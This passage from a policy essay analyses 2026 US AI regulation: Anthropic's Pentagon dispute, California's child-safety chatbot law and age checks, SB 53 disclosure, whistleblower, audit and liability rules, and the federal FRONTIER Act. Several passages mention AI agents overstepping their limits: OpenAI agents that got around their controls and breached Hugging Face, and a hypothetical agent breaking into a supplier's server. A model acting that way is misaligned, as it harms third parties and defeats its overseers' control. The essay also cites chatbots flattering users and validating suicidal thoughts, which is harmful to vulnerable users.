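The facts of the case support EFF. Anthropic's restrictions were only contractual promises, which the company had no technical way to enforce. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. Anthropic's definition of mass surveillance may also be narrower than many civil libertarians would like. The ACLU and CDT noted reports that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under FISA, which may include Americans' messages gathered under Section 702.

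A determined agency can also find another supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. In January, he had ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with it collapsed. In a leaked memo, Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

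Safety advocates should recognise this problem, because they make a similar argument about competition between laboratories. A law that applied to every supplier, or directly to the agencies, would remove the competitive disadvantage of refusing.

Anthropic's refusal was still useful. It led to a public argument about a demand most people would otherwise never have heard of, and the lawsuit made the government give its reasons.

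The Pentagon also had a fair point about who should decide, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Michael claimed that Anthropic expected officials to call it during operations for permission to depart from its restrictions. If so, no commander could sensibly have agreed to that. EFF and the coup researchers would presumably share the Pentagon's unease about giving executives so much power, but that would be a better reason to let Congress decide than to leave everything to the defence secretary.

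### Distrust of the state and control of AI companies

Civil-liberties groups may stop cooperating with safety advocates when the government wants power over the companies themselves. Near the end of his testimony, Guariglia said companies should be able to release new models without asking permission. He called limits on which models they may release "neither appropriate nor necessary" and said better protection for government computers could address the new security risks.

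Securing government computers is too narrow a remedy. It would not have protected Hugging Face, a private company, from OpenAI's agents a month later, and it would not help against an engineered virus. EFF's own essay on the export controls, published two weeks later, was less absolute.

The Pentagon dispute is a good reason to take EFF's suspicion seriously, because an administration that punished one company for criticising it could use a power to approve models in the same way. Safety advocates who ask for a licensing agency have to assume that officials like Hegseth might run it.

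Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies, agencies and outside experts to check one another. They would not conclude that the state should stay away, because secretly loyal models are easier to build in a company that nobody inspects, and people other than the president might want them.

The two sides can probably agree most easily on rules for the government's own use of AI. Congress could require a warrant before an agency uses a model to build a profile of an American from bulk data. It could also bar the armed forces from buying systems that obey one official regardless of the law. Neither rule would restrict who may publish a model or require the government to monitor private computers. These rules would do little about a terrorist or a careless laboratory, so safety advocates would still need separate measures for those risks.

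The November 2026 midterm elections may give both groups an opportunity. Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate, and Lau and colleagues report that the party and outside groups want to investigate both federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Congressional hearings could establish which agencies run models on purchased data, which Anthropic had no way to find out under its contract.

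## Child-safety laws and the split they cause

AI safety advocates and civil-liberties groups that agree about government surveillance often disagree about protecting children online. In 2026 California enacted Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, which regulates what chatbots may do with users under 18. The US House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. EFF and FIRE object that a company must find out which users are children before it can treat them differently.

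### Why child safety attracts AI safety advocates

Child-safety campaigners can point to specific deaths, while campaigners for frontier rules mostly warn about disasters that have not happened. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from turning to his family. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that his mother, Maria, spoke when Governor Newsom signed the law on 10 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists several similar cases. Most of these cases rest on allegations in lawsuits, so they are better evidence of a serious worry than of how often chatbots cause such deaths.

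Child-safety laws are also popular. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had passed the Assembly by a much narrower margin. CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots* cites a Pew survey in which nearly six in ten Americans supported banning social media for children under 16.

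AI safety advocates may also like the law's structure because it is close to what they want for frontier models. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company that allows child users must assess the risks to them and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. A company that already has staff doing this for children will find it harder to call a similar requirement for frontier models unworkable.

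The law's supporters included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Los Angeles school district. Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, also supported the child-safety bill and asked for it to be stronger. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI do not appear on the committee's list of supporters or opponents. They may still have been involved, because the list covers only positions registered on this one bill by July.

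Child-safety campaigns can also bring awkward partners. In early 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots while OpenAI was facing lawsuits over harm its chatbot had allegedly caused. Child-safety and civil-society groups criticised the measure, and Children Now, a children's advocacy group, said it had "numerous loopholes". The partners put it on hold, and its outline became the starting point for SB 1119. OpenAI publicly supported the finished law on the day Newsom signed it.

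### How a duty to children becomes a check on everyone

A law that restricts only a chatbot's conversations with minors can also affect adults. Suppose a 40-year-old woman wants to ask a chatbot, without giving her name, how to leave a violent husband. The company doesn't know she is 40, so to exempt her it has to ask for an identity document, scan her face, or guess her age from what she writes and when she writes it.

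Checking a user's age with an identity document connects her name to her questions, while guessing it from her behaviour means analysing the questions themselves. Hackers could steal either record, and a court could order the company to hand it over, so she may decide not to ask at all. *Common Dreams* (2026) quoted two press-freedom advocates who feared that age checks would give the Trump administration new ways to identify journalists' confidential sources.

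The company's incentives make this worse. If the law fines it for treating a child as an adult but not for treating an adult as a child, it will tend to put users whose age is uncertain in the children's version. It will also tend to block more there than the law requires, because it loses very little by blocking a lawful answer about contraception or depression.

None of this makes the protections a bad idea. Few people object when shops check the ages of customers buying alcohol, but a shop assistant who looks at a driving licence keeps no record of it, and customers don't tell the assistant private things they would once have written only in a diary.

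### Can technology check age without identifying people?

Supporters of age assurance reply that a company needs only an age range, not a name. It could, for example, estimate age from a face or from behaviour and then delete the data. But even an accurate estimator makes many mistakes on a large service. If a hypothetical chatbot had 9 million adult users and 1 million minors, and its estimator was wrong about 5% of each group, it would treat 450,000 adults as children and 50,000 children as adults. Whatever the error rate, adults who want to correct a mistake will probably still have to show an identity document.

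A cryptographic proof is more private. A bank or government office that already knows a person's birth date puts a signed credential on their phone. When a website requires proof of age, the phone proves that it holds a credential for someone over 18, without revealing the person's name or birth date. A well-designed system also prevents the issuer from learning which websites requested the proof. But people without the right documents or a suitable phone cannot use the system, and somebody still has to check each user's identity once.

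California chose a simpler method in a separate law, AB 1043. From 2027, operating systems will ask for the user's age during account setup, then send apps one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, or adult. Padilla's office calls this signal "privacy protective", with some justification, since the app receives no name or document. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the law treats a company that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range, even if the company ignores it.

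That privacy comes with a risk that the signal is wrong. A parent who sets up a child's tablet will probably enter the right age, but a 15-year-old who sets up his own phone may not. If the signal doesn't establish the user's age, SB 1119 requires the company to rely on an age determination under another state law, which could be more intrusive.

Experience abroad suggests that evasion is common. CBN reports that many Australian teenagers still use social media despite a ban for under-16s, and Newsom himself said that children were "figuring out a way to game that system". This evidence doesn't show how much privacy adults lose, but it makes trading privacy for child safety less attractive, because the usual remedy for evasion is a stricter check. California's signal answers much of the objection about identity as long as legislators tolerate some lying about age.

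### What Adam's Law requires

The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets a company either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Most of the other duties begin on 1 July 2027. They cover general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps sold as artificial friends, because the definition of a companion chatbot includes any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

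A company that lets children use its chatbot must take "reasonable measures" to stop it from encouraging suicide, drug use or eating disorders, producing sexual material, or simulating romance with them. The chatbot must not claim to be human or conscious, encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support, or use excessive praise or flattery. The law expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

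By default, the chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and a child may use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Users 16 and over may return to saved conversations, but a 17-year-old whose parents won't link an account cannot lift the time limits, even for schoolwork.

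The rules on suicide show how hard it is to protect both a child's safety and their privacy. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat, it must either alert a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line. It may not alert the parent if doing so would put the child in serious danger. But if the company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable, and the text makes no exception for a dangerous home. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* raised the concern that, under California's earlier chatbot law, companies may have to monitor and analyse conversations to detect such risks.

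Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Families can also sue over most of the protections, but only for actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. The legislature dropped the punitive damages that the June version had allowed.

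FIRE objects to nearly all of this. It relies on Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011. The Court held that the power to protect children does not let a state decide which ideas they may encounter. FIRE asks who will decide how much praise is excessive, and it considers a one-hour limit a restriction on how long someone may engage in lawful expression.

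The committee's staff had answered that the bill mostly covered "abhorrent content" that would probably create legal liability if an adult said it to a child. They also doubted that a chatbot acting on its own has free-speech protection, a question the courts have not settled. The first answer is convincing for sexual grooming or encouragement of suicide, but not for flattery, because an adult can legally flatter a child.

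The sponsors have evidence that flattery matters. The committee cites a Stanford study in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot also made participants less willing to repair a quarrel. The June version defined excessive flattery by its effect on the user's autonomy, but business groups called that definition subjective, and the final law doesn't define the term. FIRE's complaint about vagueness is therefore strongest here.

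FIRE is less accurate when it says that if a company applies the protections to everyone, adults will be stuck with settings only a parent can change. The company may change an adult's settings once it has "actual knowledge" that the user is not a child. But the user has to prove she is an adult, so someone who wants a long conversation with a chatbot that remembers her may still face the age check that the all-user option was supposed to avoid.

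### The KIDS Act and the Senate

The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. It combines 14 proposals, including a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which regulates online platforms, and the SAFE BOTS Act, which covers chatbots. EDUCAUSE Review's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* says chatbots that serve minors would have to make disclosures and provide crisis resources. States could keep stronger protections for minors.

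One part of the package, the SCREEN Act, explicitly requires age verification, but only for websites where more than a third of the material is sexual content harmful to minors. According to Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules*, those sites could choose their own technology but keep only the data they strictly needed. The Supreme Court has upheld a similar Texas law.

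The larger dispute is about KOSA, which states that it does not require age verification. IAPP reports that supporters repeat this. Joe Mullin of EFF replies that a disclaimer "doesn't magically eliminate legal risk", especially for small services that cannot afford a lawsuit. Mullin (2026), in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online*, points to duties that apply when a service "knows or should have known" that a user is a minor.

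The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that courts would probably ask what a reasonably diligent company would have learned. Mullin is right that this gives companies a reason to check everybody's age. The strength of that reason depends on how judges define diligence. If a company only has to notice a user who mentions her seventh-grade homework, it could comply without checking everyone, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise against waiting for the courts to decide.

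Several senators objected that the House bill was too weak. It requires platforms to have reasonable policies on a list of harms, while the Senate's KOSA includes a duty of care, which requires platforms to design their features with reasonable care to prevent harm. SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal called the House version "dead in the Senate". On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced its own KOSA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The House bill was still pending in the Senate at that point, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

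Some privacy groups did not take EFF's side. EPIC and more than a dozen other organisations supported the Youth AI Privacy Act, another bill that the committee advanced that day. It would limit manipulative chatbot design and advertising aimed at minors, and by default stop chatbots from keeping minors' personal data for more than 30 days.

### Whether the dispute has cost support for frontier rules

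There is little sign so far that EFF or FIRE has opposed a frontier bill because AI safety advocates supported a child-safety one, though it is reasonable to fear losing these groups' goodwill. EFF's complaints about SB 1047 had nothing to do with children, and the group welcomed Newsom's order on frontier AI in the same month that he signed Adam's Law. Encode and EPIC both opposed federal preemption despite Encode's support for SB 1119.

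A bargain in Congress is a more immediate danger to safety advocates. Biometric Update describes reported negotiations, led by Senator Marsha Blackburn, in which the technology industry would get limits on state AI laws and child-safety campaigners would get KOSA and other bills. Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA after reports of such a package, according to a statement from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills, and a potential giveaway*.

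A parents' group could accept that bargain in good conscience, since state rules on bioweapons and runaway models are not its concern. AI safety advocates might then lose SB 53 because their own partners supported the deal. EFF and Fight for the Future would have reason to oppose the child-safety half of the package, while Encode would oppose the other half, so the two sides of the dispute over children could end up lobbying against the same bill.

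### Designs that do not depend on age

Legislators can protect children without making companies ask users their age. They can regulate a product for everyone or regulate a product made only for children. Some California rules already do this.

| Design | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis help for every user | California's earlier chatbot law, still in force for all ages | Companies may have to analyse private conversations |
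| Honesty for every user | The same law requires notice when people might mistake a chatbot for a human | Does little for a child who knows it is a machine and trusts it anyway |
| A ban on a children's product | SB 867 bans the sale of toys containing chatbots for four years | Does not cover a chatbot on a phone |
| Privacy for every user | Extending SB 1119's limits on selling data and targeting advertisements to adults | Companies lose revenue and will resist |
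| Time and memory limits for every user | SB 1119's all-user option | Adults have to prove their age to lift the limits |

Oakland Privacy, a local digital-rights group, asked the legislature to apply SB 1119 to all users. That would solve EFF's problem but could make FIRE's worse, because a state has even less power to protect adults from flattery than to protect children from it. The rules on data, honesty and crisis help are therefore the best candidates for a shared measure, since they leave adults free to talk to a chatbot about whatever they like for as long as they like. The Stanford findings also suggest that some adults need protection too.

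Those rules would not satisfy a parent who wants a time limit or a warning that a child is in danger. Parents could get both by voluntarily setting up a child's account, which identifies the child without requiring anything from other users. But this would give the least protection to children with the least attentive parents, the group mandatory age checks are mainly meant to reach.

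## Disclosure, whistleblower protection, audits and liability as shared measures

Public disclosure, whistleblower protection, independent audits and liability for harm might also win support from both sides, because frontier developers can follow such rules and still publish a model without asking permission. Liability fits least well, since the threat of enormous damages can stop a release as effectively as a ban.

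California's legislative committees list the organisations that have registered a position on each bill. A group listed as a supporter has endorsed the bill as a whole, though perhaps not every clause. A group that appears on no list may be indifferent, short of staff or reluctant to object in public, so its silence is not evidence of support.

| Measure | Objection it mostly avoids | Objection it leaves | Known positions |
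|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Officials decide what developers may publish | Forced speech, or paperwork nobody can complete | Oakland Privacy backed SB 53; EFF opposed AB 412 and is on no final list for SB 53 |
| Whistleblower protection | The state monitors users | Reports stay secret | Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network backed SB 53, which includes it |
| Audits | The public must take a company's word | Companies pay their own auditors | Oakland Privacy backed an earlier SB 813; EFF is on no list |
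| Liability | Developers need advance approval | Developers answer for strangers' misuse | Lessig favours it for mass casualties; Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face objected to it in SB 1047 |

### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It sets two levels of duty, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that passes the compute threshold but earns no more than $500 million a year must publish seven basic facts with each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The developer must also report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to larger developers.

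A larger developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, whether it uses outside testers, and how it manages risks from models it runs only internally. With each release, the company must summarise the results of its tests for catastrophic risk. It may remove trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why.

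The law deals with fine-tuning more simply than SB 1047 did. A person becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10²⁶ operations, so the five researchers who adapted an open model to summarise medical notes would again have no duties. Business groups still wanted the law to state that a developer's obligations stop once an unrelated party substantially modifies its model.

Senator Wiener gave up a good deal to get SB 53 passed. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) describes a stronger version of the bill, and *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the changes made afterwards to satisfy opponents.

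| | July 2025, with committee amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Revenue of a large developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Loss of control that developers must report | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
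| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The lower casualty figure made the law slightly broader, but most of the other changes weakened it. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how the change to the incident-reporting rules may have weakened them. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach would count as a reportable incident only if the agents had used "deceptive techniques" to get around OpenAI's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents did get around the controls, but lawyers could dispute at length whether leaving messages in a software-package service was deceptive. The July 2025 text would probably have covered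 the breach, because it included loss of control that caused financial damage.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The state's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the deal that accompanied the governor's signature cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's law and adds mandatory audits.

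All three laws use the same compute threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models currently exceed it, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, many more open-weight developers will have to comply, although those with modest revenue will face only the lighter duties in California.

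Some digital-rights groups supported SB 53. Oakland Privacy, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Public Interest Privacy Center appear on the final list of supporters, alongside Encode and the Future of Life Institute. EFF, Mozilla and Hugging Face appear on none of the lists. Chamber of Progress, which later joined EFF's brief supporting Anthropic, opposed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups may not have had time to react to the last amendments.

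Disclosure requirements still raise the compelled-speech problem. Digital-rights groups might also dislike a clause in SB 53 that suspends the law wherever it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Such a contract could in principle keep the public from seeing information about the models that defence and intelligence agencies use.

### The disclosure duty EFF opposed

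EFF has campaigned against California's AB 412, which would require developers to keep and disclose a list of the copyrighted works in their training data. In a letter to a Senate committee, EFF (2026) said it supported "thoughtful transparency and accountability in AI", but it called this requirement effectively impossible to meet. Nobody can search the Copyright Office's records automatically on a large scale. Publishers can register photographs or articles in groups with little information about each one, and an owner may register a work after the developer has checked for it.

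The bill would apply to anyone who makes a generative model available to Californians. An amendment in May exempted universities and governments, but EFF pointed out that the bill still covered other non-commercial developers, including people who experiment with open-source models. In a separate post, EFF predicted that compliance would end up "locking in the power of the largest companies in AI", which is its usual worry about expensive rules. EFF (2025) had celebrated when legislators delayed the bill the year before, though it also called transparency in AI development "a laudable goal".

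The practical objection is convincing against a list of individual works but much weaker against a summary of data sources, which the EU already requires from providers of open models. A shorter list would not resolve EFF's other objection, which is one of principle. EFF believes the bill treats training on copyrighted work as infringement while federal courts are still deciding whether it is.

SB 53 requires companies to disclose information that they already have or can get by testing their own models, and it reserves the heavier duties for rich companies. EFF's main reasons for opposing AB 412 therefore do not apply to SB 53. This suggests that EFF could tolerate such a law, but not that it supports one.

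### Whistleblowers and lawful danger

Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. This is a serious limitation in AI, where few rules are binding and a company can do something dangerous without breaking the law. The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy.

SB 53 protects an employee who reports that a catastrophic risk is putting people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger", even if nobody has broken the law. She must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and must report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. According to the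 National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), she can bring the case herself. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Suppose a tester at a frontier company finds that a new model can disable hospital networks, and her managers decide to release it anyway. The law's new protection covers her if she tells the attorney general, but not if she leaks the finding to a newspaper. It also does not cover a colleague in sales who raises the same danger, because it applies only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees can still report violations of the law under California's general whistleblower statute.

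The tester would also lose the protection if she worked for an outside firm. Wiener dropped contractors from the bill, so it excludes many of the people best placed to find a problem, including the auditors and evaluators whom companies invite in. The METR and Redwood Research investigators who studied the July breach were also outsiders. An outsider who speaks up can lose future access, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from speaking.

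The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect current employees, former staff and contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it would apply beyond frontier developers. It would probably protect a contractor who reported that an AI surveillance tool was breaking federal privacy law, which gives digital-rights groups their own reason to support it.

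The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called SB 53's standard of danger subjective, because researchers often disagree about what is risky. Researchers do disagree, but the vague standard puts little burden on a developer. The company only has to refrain from punishing an employee who reports a danger, and does not have to accept her judgement or change its plans.

Whistleblower protection also avoids most of the objections from openness groups. It does not restrict what anyone publishes, require identity checks or burden a volunteer project with no employees. The main remaining problem is secrecy, because California exempts whistleblower reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymous totals. Confidentiality helps protect employees, but the public may never learn what they reported.

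The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy endorsed SB 53. Groups register a position on the whole bill, so these endorsements don't prove what either group thought of its whistleblower protections.

### Audits and who pays for them

Under Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any significant deviations and assesses its internal controls. State officials can see the full report, and the company must publish a summary.

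An audit of this kind mainly checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require, so a company with a vague framework, like the one xAI published in California, could pass easily. Audits are a good way to catch broken commitments, but they do much less about weak ones.

California has begun by regulating AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they carry out AI audits needed to comply with state law. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation, for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

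The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several California bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature, and suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. Business groups had described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent". In February, Wiener predicted that compulsory audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that California has already approved SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of chatbots.

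Auditors' independence is harder to secure than their expertise. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work, or from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past year. The enacted text of SB 813, as given on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verification organisation accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but auditors still have the incentive Bullock identified to please the companies that choose them.

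Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would address that incentive directly. BSA, a software trade group, raised a separate concern that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for the organisations it credentials.

Illinois's audit duty begins at $500 million in revenue, so small developers avoid the compulsory cost. A hypothetical $500,000 audit would take 0.1% of revenue from a company at that threshold, but a quarter of the budget of a laboratory with $2 million a year. California's SB 813 could harm small laboratories less directly, because it makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If judges come to treat audits as a sign of care, a laboratory that cannot afford one may look careless.

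Oakland Privacy supported SB 813 alongside the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, while Encode asked for amendments. All three took those positions on a version that would have created a state commission to write safety standards. The final law has no commission, so their positions on it may differ. EFF is again absent from the lists.

### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Under the law of negligence, a person who suffers harm can recover money by showing that somebody owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the damage. American judges sometimes express the failure as a formula. A defendant is negligent for skipping a precaution if

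B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would have reduced the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a $2 million round of tests would have cut the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. The tests were worth $10 million in avoided harm, so a developer that skipped them was careless.

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for the harm from an attack even if it had run every sensible test. This gives companies a reason to look for precautions that a court would not think to demand, and victims do not have to prove what went wrong inside the company.

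A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. SB 813 began as a strong one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm from any model certified by a private body designated by the attorney general. By the time the bill passed, all that remained of this protection was the clause that makes an audit relevant evidence.

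Full immunity for certified models would give developers certainty about their liability, including those who publish open weights. But a certificate issued before release is weak evidence of what a model can do after strangers have retrained it, and anyone harmed by a certified model would have no claim against its developer. Companies that could afford certification would also gain an advantage over those that could not.

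SB 53 does not let victims sue a developer for breaking the law's disclosure rules, but it leaves other law in place. A disclosure law can therefore still strengthen liability, because someone suing for negligence could point to a published framework that the company failed to follow.

### Why misuse is hardest for open-weight developers

The negligence formula works tolerably well for a hosted model, because its developer can take precautions such as monitoring that are unavailable once the weights are published. If tests show that a model is dangerous without its safeguards, the only effective precaution may be to withhold the weights. The burden of precaution (B) is then the whole value of the release, which is spread among thousands of users whom a court cannot identify.

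Strict liability would be harsher. Suppose a carefully tested model still has a 1% chance of contributing to an attack that causes $1 billion in damage, so the expected cost is $10 million. A company with 10 million paying customers could recover this by charging each of them an extra dollar. A non-profit that gives the model away has nobody to charge, so it might decide against releasing the model even if the release would be worth $100 million to the public.

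Safety advocates can answer that if the developer does not carry the $10 million risk, it falls on hospitals and other third parties who never agreed to carry it. An open-source licence can disclaim liability to the person who downloads the model, but a hospital attacked using the model never accepted the licence.

Negligence law already makes such a case hard to win. The hospital would have to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model, and the developer would argue that the criminal's decision was the real cause. But courts sometimes hold people responsible for enabling a crime they should have foreseen, and that argument gets stronger as evidence accumulates that users can cheaply strip safeguards from open models.

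AI agents can also cause harm that no person intended. For example, a small firm might ask an agent to repair its booking software, and the agent might break into a supplier's server to finish the job. The firm would not have ordered a crime, and the supplier could not sue the agent, because it is software.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and allow people to sue developers over unsafe design or inadequate warnings. If the system was an agent built on another company's model, the model's supplier could then sue the company that made the agent. Businesses that deploy a system would also be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it. This liability would help an open-weight developer whose model someone else had made dangerous, though the developer would gain little if that person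 was anonymous or had no money.

Product liability normally covers what a company supplies to others. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage in July, so Hugging Face would probably have needed an ordinary negligence claim. The failure to isolate the test properly would have been a good starting point for that claim.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, includes a safe harbour for AI developers. It would shield them from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided they publish documents on how the systems work and what their limits are. This rewards disclosure, but the bill is designed for bad advice given to a professional who can check it. It is unclear how it would apply to an AI agent that acts before anyone has checked its decision.

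Lessig is the clearest supporter of liability from the open-source tradition, though he speaks only for himself. A narrower rule might attract others. It could apply only to catastrophic harm, and only to developers above a high threshold who were careless before release, with a defence if someone else's later training supplied the dangerous ability. Mozilla and its allies would have less to object to, because developers would be liable only for what they could control. But a hospital attacked with a carefully tested open model could then sue only the attacker.

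## The FRONTIER Act and the bargaining over a federal law

Most of the measures that both sides might accept are already law in some state, so any federal version has to settle what happens to the state laws. In 2026, several groups' positions depended more on that question than on any safety duty.

### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its rules for frontier developers mostly followed those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A developer that passed 10²⁶ operations and earned more than $50 million would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 15 days. Larger developers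 would also have to publish a safety framework and, every six months, hire a federally licensed organisation to verify it. The draft would also bar retaliation against employees who reported violations of federal AI law.

Two lesser provisions concerned civil liberties. One would direct the Commerce Department to study how officials press AI companies over their models' output and to recommend remedies for unlawful censorship, a concern close to FIRE's. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the other would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035. That law lets companies exchange information about threats without antitrust liability. Privacy groups fought it in 2015 because this sharing could also pass personal data to the government.

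The fight was over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. For three years, states could not make or enforce any law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model, though they could still regulate how companies offered and used one. The Future of Privacy Forum doubted that regulating development could be clearly separated from regulating use. For example, a chatbot law that forces a company to retrain its model arguably regulates development.

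Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition letter, accepted that some of the draft was worthwhile but called everything except the ban on state regulation "wrapping". Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objected that oversight would fall to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the preemption clause in court against state measures. Bullock, a safety advocate, had much the same complaint as the consumer groups, and thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because of its preemption.

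### What the July bill changed

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets up three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model.
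- **Large frontier developers** also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They must register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year.
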